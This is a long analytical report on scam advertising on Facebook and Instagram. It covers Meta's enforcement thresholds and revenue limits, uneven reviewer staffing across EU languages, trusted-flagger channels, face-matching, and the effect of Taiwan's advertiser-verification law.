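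Large advertisers could reasonably be allowed more strikes, since a retailer that runs 100,000 ads a year could collect 500 strikes if one ad in 200 broke a rule, perhaps by accident. But this reasoning supports measuring the share of ads that break the rules, and it does not explain why a company like Beijing Tengze kept its account when more than half of its ads broke them.

Four fraudulent campaigns that Meta removed in 2025 had been bringing in $67 million a month. That year a Meta employee began circulating a weekly report on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams. Reuters checked five accounts named in one of these reports and found two still active more than six months later. Meta took them down after Reuters asked about them.

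### The limit on lost revenue

In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers also could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of its total revenue, according to a document from February. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Meta's revenue in those six months was $90 billion, so the limit was about $135 million. This included revenue lost when the team blocked honest ads by mistake.

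The clearest scam ads earned Meta about $3.5 billion every six months, so a $135 million limit would equal only about 4% of that revenue. The team could probably have removed more, because other advertisers' ads can fill the freed space. If replacement ads recovered nine-tenths of the lost revenue, the team could have removed ads worth $1.35 billion, or about 39%. Either way, such a limit discourages a lower ban threshold, because banning an honest shop counts as much toward the limit as banning a scammer that spends the same amount.

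Stone said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's other plans partly support him. After a meeting with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, in October 2024, managers set a target of cutting the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and banned goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025. That cut of 2.8 percentage points is almost 19 times the supposed limit, so Meta must have expected to replace most of the lost revenue, rely on other measures or exceed the limit. But the manager's warning to the team, which began "Let's be cautious", suggests at least the people doing the work took the figure seriously.

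The documents also show that Meta expected penalties of up to $1 billion over scam ads. A November 2024 document put Meta's income from scam ads with "higher legal risk" at $3.5 billion every six months. That group includes ads that falsely claim to represent a public figure, as deepfake endorsements do. The document said this income almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads". It also said Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent, rather than volunteer to vet advertisers more closely. Stone denied that this was company policy.

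### Ads that run while they await review

Some advertisers get extra time after Meta's software flags their ads. China blocks Facebook and Instagram but lets Chinese companies use them to advertise to people abroad. Meta sells most of this advertising through 11 large Chinese agencies, which earn a commission of about 10% and place ads through special agency accounts. These accounts brought in much of the $18 billion that Meta earned from China in 2024.

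When the software flags an ordinary advertiser's ad, it often shuts the ad down immediately. An ad from one of the top agencies stays up until a person reviews it, under a policy that Meta called "mistake prevention". If the reviewers are busy, the review can take days, and sometimes it never happens. One document described the extra time as "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives by gaining massive impressions".

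This delay can occur without any report from the public, so it is part of the exposure window but not removal latency. A legal deadline that starts with a user's report would not shorten it unless someone also reported the ad. Meta could eliminate the delay by pausing flagged ads during review. An honest advertiser would then lose some days of advertising, a much smaller loss than a ban.

Scammers outside the big agencies can get these accounts too, because the agencies share them with smaller resellers. Horwitz tested this in November 2025 by telling three resellers that he wanted to run ads that broke Meta's rules. Each set up an account for him for $30 or less, plus a share of his spending. In the ads, he asked whether people wanted to earn 10% a week. The ads started to go live within 20 minutes and reached more than 20,000 users in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. He told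 everyone who responded that he was a reporter. The test shows that the accounts were easy to get, but not whether the special protection kept the ads up, since Meta's software may never have flagged them.

Meta had already shown that it could reduce the problem. In 2024 it calculated that 19% of its revenue from China came from scams, gambling, pornography and other banned content. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. Meta then asked the team to pause its work and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. A late 2024 document linked the pause to a change of strategy and a "follow-up from Zuck".

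Stone said that the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had not ordered Meta to disband it, but had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide, including in China. He also said that the teams had doubled their goal for reducing fraud (Fortune, 2025). Meta said that it had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before anyone saw them. These statements don't explain why the share of banned ads rose again after the team stopped work.

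In May 2025 staff found 800 accounts that had run $28 million of prohibited ads in a month. More than three-quarters of the spending came from accounts with partner protections. One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies responsible, and a colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only accounts responsible for $2.8 million of the monthly total. Stone told Reuters that these numbers were not final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

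### Reports ignored and scams outside the rules

In 2023 Meta's safety staff estimated that users were sending about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of those reports. Staff hoped to reduce that to 75%.

The estimate concerns messages, so it does not show how Meta handled reports of ads. It also dates from a period of layoffs at Meta, and Stone said the company had since substantially expanded the staff who work on scam advertising. But the results for ads were not much better a year later, when Meta removed only 8% of those CERT Polska reported.

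In October 2024 someone took over a Royal Canadian Air Force recruiter's Facebook account and posted a picture of a fake employment badge with her face on it, along with claims that she had grown rich from cryptocurrency. She reported the account several times and asked her friends to do the same, and she estimates that Meta received more than 100 reports. About a month later a former colleague told her that he had lost C$40,000. At least four other military colleagues also lost money before Meta took the account offline. Meta declined to comment.

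Meta sometimes reviews a reported scam and finds that it breaks no rule. In autumn 2024 the Singapore police gave Meta a list of 146 scams aimed at people in the country. Meta's staff found that only 23% of them, or about 34, violated its policies. The others, according to a Meta presentation, "violate the spirit of the policy, but not the letter". They included offers of 80% off a designer brand, fake concert tickets and job ads from people posing as major technology companies. Clear, narrow rules help reviewers make consistent decisions and protect honest shops that offer steep discounts, but a reviewer who follows them can still leave a scam online.

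In April 2025 Meta staff also discovered $250,000 worth of cryptocurrency scam ads from an account that claimed to belong to Canada's prime minister. That sum would buy several million views at the prices scammers paid in the United Kingdom. An internal document contained the comment "Current policies would not flag this account!" Stone said Meta had removed the ads for other reasons.

The deepfake of Ronaldo Nazário broke a written rule, but front-line reviewers could not enforce it. In its May 2025 ruling on the case, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta give these reviewers signs to look for, such as watermarks left by editing software or a voice that does not match the lips. Meta replied in August that it was "assessing feasibility". It still enforced the rule only in cases escalated to a specialist team. Meta argued that deciding whether a video shows a celebrity, and whether it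 is fake, depends on context and can require regional expertise. It was working on face-matching tools to help reviewers.

That objection is fair for an obscure politician, but less so for a footballer as famous as Ronaldo. Even a reviewer who didn't recognize him could have seen that the video promised one game and linked to another, which Meta's spam rules prohibit.

### Why removal totals do not measure delay

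Meta answers much of this criticism by citing the number of ads it removes. Meta's *Scams Are Bad for Business* (2025) reported that the company had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far that year. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) put the total for 2025 at 159 million, 92% of them removed before anyone reported them.

These figures do not show how long the ads were up. Meta counts an ad it blocked before its first view the same as one it removed after a million views, and it counts both as removed "before anyone reported" if nobody complained. Meta removed the remaining 8%, almost 13 million ads, after a report, and it has not published how long that took.

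Ads can get a lot of exposure before Meta removes them. The Facebook pages that Meta took down after Debunk.org's reports were linked to about 5.9 million ads. According to SecurityBrief UK, Debunk.org estimated that these ads had a combined reach of 2.34 billion, or about 400 per ad, though that total may include the same person many times.

A high total can also mean that there are more scams to remove. If a scammer uploads 1,000 copies of a deepfake and Meta removes them all, the total rises by 1,000, even if the scammer replaces every copy. This makes companies hard to compare, especially as Google sells more advertising than Meta and neither company publishes how many scam ads it misses. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* takes the gap between Meta's 134 million removals and the 415 million scam ads that Google removed in 2024 as a sign that Meta is doing worse. An internal Meta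 review from April 2025 is better evidence for that conclusion. It examined online forums where fraudsters discuss their work and concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta than on Google.

Meta also points to the fall in user reports of scam ads. Platformer doubts this is much cause for celebration, since Meta's own staff had found that the company ignored most valid reports. Meta itself warns against relying on user reports alone. Its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) explains that people often don't recognize a scam or don't realize they have fallen for one, so they never report it.

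Meta already tells advertisers how many people have seen each ad, so it could publish how many views scam ads got before removal, and how long each removal took after the ad's first view and after its first report.

### How ads for known nudity apps get through

Meta does not publish such figures, so outsiders have to look for the ads it missed. Indicator found 11,336 ads for undressing apps in 2026, and Meta had never acted on 1,616 of them. More than half of all the ads (5,909) promoted websites or came from publishers that Indicator had already reported to Meta.

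The ban threshold probably doesn't explain those 5,909 ads. Software may not reliably distinguish a fake investment offer from a real one, but it can recognize a site that a journalist has already reported simply by checking the web address against a list. Many of these advertisers evidently kept using the same addresses.

Meta told Indicator that criminals were changing their tactics to avoid moderation and that it would review the ads. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Meta removed over 344,000 ads for such apps, far more than Indicator found, and sent legal warnings to 46 companies. Indicator counted only the ads it could find, so its count does not show what share of all such ads Meta misses.

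Some of the ads may have come through the favoured agencies. Indicator cites a July 2026 report by the Tech Transparency Project, a US watchdog group, which traced thousands of ads for undressing apps to one of Meta's largest Chinese partners. At least 40 ads in Indicator's own sample seemed to be linked to that company, judging by similar names.

### What changed in 2026

Meta does not appear to have announced any change to the 95% threshold, the strike limits or the extra review for agency ads. Its main public commitment in 2026 was a goal, announced in March, of getting 90% of its ad revenue from advertisers whose identity it has verified by the end of the year, up from 70%. According to The Record, Meta described the remaining 10% as coming from low-risk businesses such as "local ice cream shops".

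In its preliminary findings of 3 December 2026, the European Commission faulted Meta for failing to introduce or adapt measures to detect fake accounts that post large numbers of scam ads, often automatically. It suggested that Meta give its reviewers better training and more resources to recognize such ads. Meta "firmly" rejected the findings, according to an Associated Press report cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU Says Meta Failed to Stop Scam Ads on Facebook, Instagram* (2026).

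In its August 2026 threat report, Meta said its detection systems had helped cut user reports about the most frequently impersonated celebrities by over 80%. But it also found that scammers had moved on to local doctors, soldiers, aid workers and financial advisers, whose identities victims find harder to check. Reports about celebrities would fall even if scammers had only switched to impersonating other people. Meta's face-matching for celebrities works only for those who enrol, and a doctor known mainly to her own patients is unlikely to be enrolled.

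## Why small-language markets get less enforcement

Local doctors and newsreaders are hardest to protect in small-language markets, countries whose main language has few speakers and few platform reviewers. In the first half of 2025, Meta listed 635 reviewers for German and three for Estonian. CERT Polska and others blame a lack of local-language staff when scam ads stay up. The shortage is real, but reports of scam ads also fail in German, English and Spanish, and hiring more reviewers would not fix every failure in small countries.

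### Reviewers by language

The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report on their moderators' language skills at least every six months, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) gives the combined number of Facebook and Instagram reviewers for each official EU language. The table compares these numbers with monthly Facebook users in the main EU country where each language is spoken.

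| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users (millions) | Reviewers per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maltese | 1 | under 1 | over 1 |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Estonian | 3 | under 1 | over 3 |
| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 | 5.5 |
| Greek | 42 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| Bulgarian | 60 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| French | 606 | 42.9 | 14.1 |
| German | 635 | 32.9 | 19.3 |
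| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 | 24.3 |

German has about seven times as many reviewers per user as Latvian and four times as many as Lithuanian. But small languages do not always have fewer reviewers per user. Bulgarian has nearly the same ratio as French, and Croatian has a higher one than German, perhaps because Croatian speakers can also review posts in Serbian. Polish has many more speakers than Lithuanian but hardly more reviewers per user.

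Very small teams also can't cover every hour of the week, which the ratios don't show. Three Estonian reviewers who each worked 40 hours a week, never overlapped and never took a holiday would cover 120 of the week's 168 hours. For the other 48 hours, nobody on duty could read Estonian, and a 12-hour scam ad could start and finish in that time. About 150 of the 635 German reviewers could be on duty at any given time.

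These numbers are a poor guide to how many people check ads. Meta says its ad review relies mainly on automated tools, so the language teams may see few ads. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content that requires no particular language, such as nudity. Machine translation can help a reviewer read an Estonian ad, but it can't help them recognize an Estonian newsreader. About two-thirds of the reviewers listed work in Spanish or Portuguese, but those teams also cover content from outside the EU.

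Adding up the moderators listed for each language can also count the same person several times. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines the reports for the second half of 2025, the first to follow a common EU format. In these reports, Meta listed all its reviewers as proficient in English, although only 4% worked exclusively in it. X listed more English-speaking moderators than it had moderators in total. YouTube reported 6,024 moderators who worked in no particular language, without explaining what they did. Ranking the companies by their number of moderators in each language would therefore compare different things.

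TikTok had six moderators for Estonian in the first half of 2024 and none for Maltese or Irish, according to Euronews (2024). Its eight Croatian moderators also handled Serbian posts. TikTok said it still covered at least one official language of every EU country, which is possible because English is an official language of both Malta and Ireland. A report about an ad in Maltese could therefore go to a moderator who cannot read the ad.

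Meta's content reviewer counts grew mainly in the large languages. In spring 2024, it had 242 people reviewing content in German, 226 in French, six in Lithuanian, three in Estonian and two in Latvian, according to an article on Nordot. A year later, the counts for German and French had more than doubled, while Estonian still had three. Some of the growth may reflect a change in how Meta counts reviewers.

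Both companies have since reported fewer moderators. Social Media Today reports that Meta's EU total fell from about 7,700 in its first 2026 report to about 5,900 in its second. TikTok's fell from 6,354 in October 2024 to 3,738 in the first half of 2026, according to Shopifreaks' *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). In that half-year, software made 94.1% of TikTok's removals without human review, Social Media Today reports.

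How well software works in small languages therefore matters more than it did. Meta publishes one relevant measure, the share of automated removals of ordinary posts that it later reversed. In the first half of 2025, this share was 6.4% for Estonian and 8.0% for Lithuanian, compared with 18.5% for German and 23.1% for Italian. The software may make fewer mistakes in Estonian, but a low rate could also mean that it removes only the most obvious violations or that fewer Estonians appeal. The measure also doesn't count scams that the software misses.

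### One script in many languages

Scammers need far less local knowledge than reviewers do. In less than four weeks in early 2026, Bitdefender recorded 310 campaigns in more than 15 languages and saw their ads about 26,000 times. The most widespread script was a fake news story about a television interview in which a well-known journalist confronts a banker, who accuses the journalist of lying to millions of citizens, tears off the microphone and storms out. The British and Norwegian versions differed only in the names and the language. The banker was Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, in the British version and Ida Wolden Bache, the governor of Norway's central bank, in the Norwegian one.

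The people running these campaigns did not have to be local either. Bitdefender found Russian words in the advertisers' internal labels, including those for "Italy", "Spain" and "languages", and Ukrainian text in three campaigns. It suspects that two or three groups share a toolkit and pass it to operators in different regions. A scammer with a working Italian ad can translate it into Croatian for almost nothing, and one Croatian victim may repay the cost, but a platform that relies on native-speaking moderators has to hire and train them for each new language.

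But reuse also lets platforms find scams without knowing the language. Bitdefender linked campaigns in different countries by their shared tracking codes and web infrastructure. If Meta identifies a scam in Italian, it can look for the same codes behind Greek ads. Meta already uses software that matches identical or nearly identical links, text, images and video. Because it runs the ad system, it can also see connections between accounts that outsiders cannot.

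Meta could have stopped a page called The Social Nest this way. The page appeared in April 2025 and ran about 500 ads for unapproved medical products in 40 days. According to EDMO's *Meta's Failure to Curb Digital Scams*, an investigation by a European network of fact-checkers, the ads led to websites in eight languages, from German to Bulgarian. The Greek site displayed the health ministry's logo. The Ad Library named the sponsor as Fraschetta Gourmet, apparently a restaurant in Rome. Even a reviewer who read neither Greek nor Bulgarian could have noticed that a restaurant was an unlikely seller of supposed diabetes cures in eight languages.

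Hiring native speakers may not help if they work outside the country a scam targets. The Danish fact-checkers Tjekdet found investment ads that led to the scam only when someone clicked from a Danish internet address. Visitors from elsewhere saw a harmless website. The security expert Peter Kruse told Tjekdet that moderators without a Danish address "have no chance" of spotting the fraud. Platforms could route reviewers' clicks through Danish connections, although scammers also try to detect and turn away visitors who disguise their location.

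### Flaggers in Lithuania and Greece

Debunk.org, the Lithuanian organization whose formal reports Meta almost always upholds, had reported more than a million suspected investment scam ads by the end of September 2025. Users had seen them about 1.4 billion times, and the advertisers may have paid up to €20 million, according to an estimate Debunk.org's Viktoras Daukšas gave Investigate Europe. Meta allows trusted flaggers only 20 links per report, so linking to each of a million ads would take 50,000 reports.

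Debunk.org gets around the limit by reporting the pages that run the ads. Based on figures in its *2025 Yearly Report of Trusted Flagger Work* (2026), it averaged about 18 pages per report, close to the maximum, so the limit probably did constrain its work. Each page had run about 225 ads on average. A flagger without software to map networks of these pages would find it much harder to work at that scale.

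Meta took an average of 7.4 hours to decide each of 76 reports in its fastest week, and 332.8 hours, or almost 14 days, to decide each of ten in its slowest. Debunk.org used the same template for every report, so Meta's workload may explain more of this variation than the quality of the evidence. Daukšas told Investigate Europe that some decisions took months, which can't be confirmed or ruled out from the weekly averages.

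These results show that an organization in a country of fewer than three million people can get Meta to act if it has the right reporting channel and enough evidence. They do not measure enforcement in Lithuanian, because Debunk.org reports ads aimed at people across the EU.

Greece offers a more direct test of the trusted-flagger channel. The Greek telecommunications regulator made Greece Fact Check a trusted flagger (Greece Fact Check, 2026). Google recognized its status on 24 February 2025 and Meta on 19 March. In several experiments described by EDMO, the organization first reported scams on Meta's platforms as an ordinary user, and Meta replied that they did not break its rules. When it reported the same scams as a trusted flagger, Meta removed them every time.

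The scams were in the same language in both rounds, so Meta could evidently recognize them. But it may have reserved its few Greek-speaking reviewers for priority reports, in which case the shortage would still matter. Another weakness of the experiments is that the trusted-flagger report always came second, so a second report through the ordinary channel might also have succeeded. EDMO does not give the number of scams tested.

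Even the better channel can be slow, or lead to removal only after a video has spread widely. Thanos Sitistas, the founder of Greece Fact Check, told Investigate Europe that Meta sometimes took up to a month to decide. When he reported a deepfake of a British investor in October 2025, Meta removed it right away, but it already had 12.3 million views.

In October 2025, Investigate Europe counted 46 trusted flaggers, organizations whose reports get priority from platforms, in 17 of the EU's 27 countries. The other ten countries had none, and only about a third of the flaggers covered scams. Neither governments nor platforms pay them for the work. A small country may have just one or two organizations able to do it, and if they run out of money, nobody may be left to file priority reports about local scams.

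### Faked newsreaders in Nigeria

Newsreaders in Nigeria describe the same problem, even though the country has more than 200 million people and its official language is English. Scammers used a deepfake of the broadcaster Olamide Odekunle in a Facebook ad for a fraudulent trading platform. iAfrica reports that the ad stayed up for weeks although users and news media had flagged it. The television presenter Kayode Okikiolu said he "was being used to mislead people" in another fake, which showed him endorsing miracle drugs.

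According to iAfrica, a fact-checker named Olayinka reported identical scam ads in Europe and Nigeria. Meta quickly removed the European ad but left the Nigerian one up for days. FactCheckHub, a Nigerian fact-checking organization, also found that ads aimed at Africans often stayed online even when Meta had quickly removed similar ones aimed at Europeans.

If the two ads were identical, language cannot explain the difference, but this is one person's account of one pair of ads. iAfrica doesn't give the exact times or say how Olayinka reported each ad, and a report through a priority channel in Europe could have produced the same result. FactCheckHub's review covers more ads but provides no removal rates or average times. The Nigerian evidence is still a good reason to run a controlled test.

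Kehinde Adegboyega of the Human Rights Journalists Network of Nigeria says Meta set up an election operations centre and multilingual moderation in South Africa but left Nigerians to deal with these problems themselves. Nigeria has more people, so if he is right, population does not determine where Meta invests.

### Face-matching and the people it misses

Recognizing a face does not require knowing a language, so face-matching could be especially useful in small countries. Meta began testing it against scam ads in October 2024. When its software flags a possible scam ad that contains a public figure's face, Meta compares that face with the person's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta confirms that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad.

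Meta's first large trial of its facial recognition tool covered about 50,000 public figures around the world. Meta enrolled them by default and let them opt out. It left out the EU and the United Kingdom, where regulators had not yet cleared the tool, and introduced it there in March 2025 as an opt-in. EU data protection law treats facial recognition data as sensitive and generally requires explicit consent to use it.

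An opt-in system works best for people with managers or lawyers to handle such requests. A regional newsreader may not know the tool exists, and Meta may not regard a family doctor as a public figure. EU DisinfoLab's *Clickbait cures* describes an investigation by the research group Reset Tech into a long-running campaign that used images of real doctors to sell unproven supplements across Europe. Meta and Google removed the ads but often left the accounts behind them active.

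Some fakes don't depict a living person who could enrol in face matching. The largest scam that Debunk.org reported in 2025 used thousands of Facebook pages with "Dr." in their names, most of which falsely claimed to belong to medical professionals or clinics. Meta removed 5,360 of these pages and two million ads. When a doctor is invented, there is no real person's profile picture to match. About 40% of the campaigns in Bitdefender's sample promised shocking revelations from a celebrity's will, and some of those celebrities, such as the French television host Thierry Ardisson, had recently died.

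The tool may also miss cloaked ads that seem harmless, because it compares faces only after other software has flagged an ad as suspicious. Meta could check every ad for enrolled faces, but that would mean scanning many people in legitimate ads who never agreed to this.

Wider enrolment would be easier to arrange. A broadcaster could ask all its presenters for consent and enrol them together, and a medical association could do the same for its members. In a country the size of Estonia, a few such organizations could cover most of the nationally known faces.

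### Other explanations

Reviewer numbers do not predict where scammers advertise in Bitdefender's counts. Bitdefender found about six campaigns in Croatia and five in Germany, although Germany has 14 times as many Facebook users and fewer reviewers per user. Poland, with few reviewers per user, had the most campaigns, about 40. But France has more than twice as many reviewers per user as Poland and still had about 25. These figures are weak evidence for or against a link, because Bitdefender counted the campaigns it found rather than a random sample, and scammers may choose a country for reasons unrelated to enforcement.

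Low advertising revenue could explain why Meta hires few reviewers for a small country, since another reviewer costs the same however much the market brings in. But Denmark, one of the richest countries in Europe, has about as many reviewers per Facebook user as Lithuania. Low revenue also gives Meta less reason to leave scam ads up in a small market, because it loses less money by blocking them.

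Weak regulation is a better explanation for the gap between Europe and Nigeria. Meta's internal documents describe a policy of acting when regulation was imminent, and scammers blocked in one country may move to another. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Facebook failed to block thousands of political ads peddling false information* (2024) found that Meta's enforcement varied hugely between countries and was particularly strong in the United Kingdom. The stronger enforcement there could be due to British regulators, English-language software or attention from British journalists.

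Regulation explains less within the EU, where the same Act applies in all 27 countries and the Commission supervises Meta across them. But national authorities differ in how active they are. In the first half of 2025, Lithuanian authorities sent Meta 457 orders to act against illegal content on Facebook, while Latvian and Greek authorities sent none. German authorities sent 744, but Lithuania sent about nine times as many per user. The orders covered hate speech and other offences as well as fraud. If official pressure makes Meta more careful, scam ads should come down sooner in Lithuania than in Latvia.

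Local monitors affect both enforcement and what the public knows about it. Lithuania's problem is well documented because Debunk.org has built software to find these ads. A country with no such organization may appear to have fewer scams because nobody is counting them. More monitoring could therefore raise the number of scams recorded in a country even as its residents become safer.

Meta may instead handle reports of ads badly in every language. German has more reviewers per user than French, Italian or Polish, yet Meta took about 12 days to delete reported fakes of Frank Thelen in Germany. EDMO found that fact-checkers in Spain and Ireland, as well as in Lithuania and the Czech Republic, had noticed a lack of response from Meta.

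Meta's figures support this explanation. In the first half of 2025, people in the EU who had reported advertising or commercial content on Facebook challenged Meta's decisions 306,193 times. Those complaints led to 803 removals, or about one in 380. For ordinary posts, about one complaint in ten succeeded. Many of the complaints may have concerned honest ads, and some of the ads had probably ended before Meta reconsidered them. Still, most of the EU's Facebook users live in countries with widely spoken languages, so a shortage of reviewers who speak small languages such as Estonian cannot be the main reason for such a low success rate across the EU.

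Controlled comparisons could separate these explanations. Scammers already run the same script in many places, so researchers could make these comparisons without publishing any scams themselves. They could find matching ads, report them in the same way at the same time and record when each one stopped running.

| Comparison | What stays the same | Result that would point to language |
|---|---|---|
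| Latvian and Russian versions, both shown in Latvia | Country, regulator and approximate ad revenue | Meta removes the Russian version sooner |
| English versions in Ireland and Nigeria | Language | Meta removes both equally fast |
| Lithuanian and German versions, each reported by users and by trusted flaggers | The script | The German version does better through both channels |
| Danish ad reviewed by Danish speakers from Danish and foreign internet addresses | Language and reviewers' skills | Reviewers recognize the scam equally often from both addresses |

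The first two comparisons would be the most informative, because each separates language from country. If Meta removed 40% of ads in one language and 20% in another, researchers would need about 80 ads in each language to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to match the ads by age and remaining budget, so they don't mistake an ad that ended on its own for one that Meta removed.

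Meta publishes a single median response time for reports of illegal content on Facebook across the EU, which was 9.2 hours in the first half of 2025. Reports in the largest languages could dominate that figure, so Estonian reports could take ten times as long without visibly changing it. Meta could use its own records to publish separate figures for each language and country, with ads counted apart from ordinary posts, which would show whether Estonians wait longer than Germans.

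## Advertiser identity checks in Taiwan, Singapore and Japan

Advertiser verification checks a buyer's legal identity before an ad may run. Unlike reviewing an Estonian ad, this does not require understanding the ad's language. Taiwan has required verification of every advertiser on the largest platforms since the start of 2025, and its government now finds over 90% fewer investment and impersonation scam ads. In Meta's own tests, verification reduced scam ads by much less, and ads blocked in Taiwan ran more often in other countries.

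### What an identity check covers

To buy most ads on Facebook or Instagram, a customer needs only a user account, which requires an email address or phone number, a name and a date of birth. If Meta does not check these details, a banned fraudster can sign up again, according to Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on internal Meta documents. According to one of the documents, from 2022, 70% of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products. Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company routinely disables such accounts, some on the day they open. However, a scammer can open a new account the same day for free.

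Taiwan's technical rules, in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *網路廣告平臺業者驗證身分技術方式及詐欺防制計畫透明度報告格式內容*, describe a fuller check. An advertiser who signs up online must send a copy of an identity document and pass one more test. The test can be a bank account match, a face scan, a live video call in which the advertiser holds up the document, or a one-time password, which proves little more than control of a phone. A company sends its registration certificate. The platform must check both whoever pays for the ad and whoever places it, and an agent must show that the client authorized the purchase.

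Identity verification mainly makes banned accounts harder to replace, because each new account needs another person's or company's identity. This makes a ban more likely to prevent a scammer's next ad, which it does only if the scammer has no other account available. Verification does not check the ad itself, so a scammer with a genuine passport can still run a deepfake until someone detects it. It also does not make Meta answer reports faster.

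Scammers can also use other identities. An opinion article in Taipei Times (2025) warned that they could use overseas and shell companies, whose owners are hard for Taiwanese police to trace. They can also hijack an honest advertiser's account or rent an account from an agency. A Reuters reporter rented one for $30 or less.

### From financial ads to all ads in Taiwan

In 2023 scam ads in Taiwan often used the names of business figures such as Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. That autumn the government gave platforms 24 hours after a police notice to remove a fraudulent investment ad, Taipei Times (2023) reported. The fine was NT$120,000 (about US$3,700) per breach, rising to NT$600,000 for each breach after the fifth. Platforms also had to tell the police who had paid for the ad.

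Legislation that year also required platforms to verify anyone advertising financial products. According to the internal documents, Taiwanese regulators told Meta privately that it had to carry out these checks and respond to fraud reports within 24 hours. Meta asked for more time and got it, but the regulators were still dissatisfied months later. In 2024 they demanded that platforms verify all advertisers. The broader rule also covers investment scams presented as free courses or chat groups, which a platform might not recognize as financial ads.

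The new demand became part of the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act of 31 July 2024. The Presidential Office's gazette, *總統府公報 第 7734號* (2024), sets out the platforms' duties and the fines for neglecting them.

| Duty of the platform | Ordinary fine (NT$) | Fine in serious cases (NT$) |
|---|---|---|
| Verify who places and who pays for an ad | 200,000 to 5 million | 1 million to 25 million |
| Name them in the ad and label any deepfake of a person | 200,000 to 5 million | 1 million to 25 million |
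| Remove a fraudulent ad by the deadline after an official notice | 500,000 to 10 million | 2.5 million to 100 million |

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024) set the removal deadline at 24 hours and applied the rules to Google, YouTube, LINE, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The verification duty took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the law firm Winkler Partners' guide, *Online Advertising Platforms’ Anti-Fraud Liability in Taiwan*. The guide adds that a platform that misses the removal deadline may share liability for the losses of people who believed the ad. A Taiwanese victim in Judy Skene's position could therefore seek compensation from Meta as well as from an untraceable scammer.

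Meta's staff wrote that regulators had threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad, close to the Act's ordinary maximum of NT$5 million. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profit in Taiwan and that leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta hurried to verify advertisers before the deadlines.

That calculation is easy to believe. Ads that broke Meta's rules against false advertising and banned products made up about 18% of its advertising in Taiwan and brought in about $342 million a year. Fines of $180,000 each for 1,900 ads would have equalled that income. In the worst week of 2024, the Taiwanese government's software detected 77,484 suspicious investment ads. If one in 40 had led to a fine, the platforms' fines for that week would have exceeded Meta's annual income from its rule-breaking ads.

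The fines Taiwan has imposed are far smaller. In May 2025 it fined Meta NT$1 million over two ads that did not name the advertiser and the payer. At the end of June it added NT$15 million for 23 more cases, which the ministry called "a major systematic oversight", according to Taipei Times (2025). The second fine works out to about US$22,000 per case, an eighth of the threatened amount. Both fines were for failing to disclose names, which officials can easily see, but it is harder to establish from outside whether Meta properly checked the person behind a name.

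A third fine, of NT$2.5 million, was for slow removal. Taipei Times (2025) reported that the Taipei city government notified Meta of 1,763 infractions on Facebook between 18 June and 14 July 2025, and that 77 of them concerned false ads Meta had failed to remove in time. If Meta dealt with the others on time, it met the deadline in about 96% of cases. When CERT Polska reported ads from an ordinary account, Meta removed 8% of them, however long it took. The notices in Taiwan came from an authority and carried the threat of a fine, so the difference fits the pattern in the copyright audit of X.

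Meta blamed the missed deadlines on printed notices. The city sent these every one or two days, and Meta's staff had to type in long web addresses, in which they could mistake a 1 for an l or a 0 for an O. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *MODA Accelerates Takedown of Fraudulent Content by Digitizing Workflows* reports that local governments could send notices electronically from 1 September. Electronic notices can also shorten the wait before the 24-hour limit begins. With printed notices, an ad that an official found just after one batch went out could run for a day or two before the next batch started the 24-hour limit.

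### Falls of 96% and 29%

Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs told Reuters that stricter regulation over the past year had cut investment scam ads by 96% and impersonation ads by 94%. The decline has continued, according to the ministry's *United Against Fraud* (2026). Investment scam ads fell from 77,484 a week in the worst weeks of 2024 to an average of 388 a week in June 2026, and impersonation ads fell from 38,139 to 670.

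The figure was much lower in Meta's tests, where verification immediately reduced scam ads by as much as 29% in the countries that required it, including Taiwan and Singapore.

| | Taiwan's ministry | Meta's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Falls of 96% and 94% | Fall of up to 29% |
| Ads counted | Investment and impersonation ads that the ministry's software detects | Scam ads, by Meta's own definition |
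| Period | About a year | Immediately after verification began |
| Possible causes | All of Taiwan's measures together | Verification |

Both results can be true. If verification cut scam ads by 29%, Taiwan's other measures would have had to remove about 94% of the remaining 71% to bring the total down to 4% of its original level.

Taiwan also introduced other measures. Its fraud-reporting website opened on 30 September 2024, and officials pass confirmed cases to the platforms, which must remove them within 24 hours. The ministry has scanned ads with its own software since December 2023. Taipei Times (2025) reported in June that the ministry credited this scanning with a drop in fake celebrity ads from over 30,000 a week in May 2024 to fewer than 1,000. Six months later, the ministry told Reuters that stricter regulation had caused a very similar drop.

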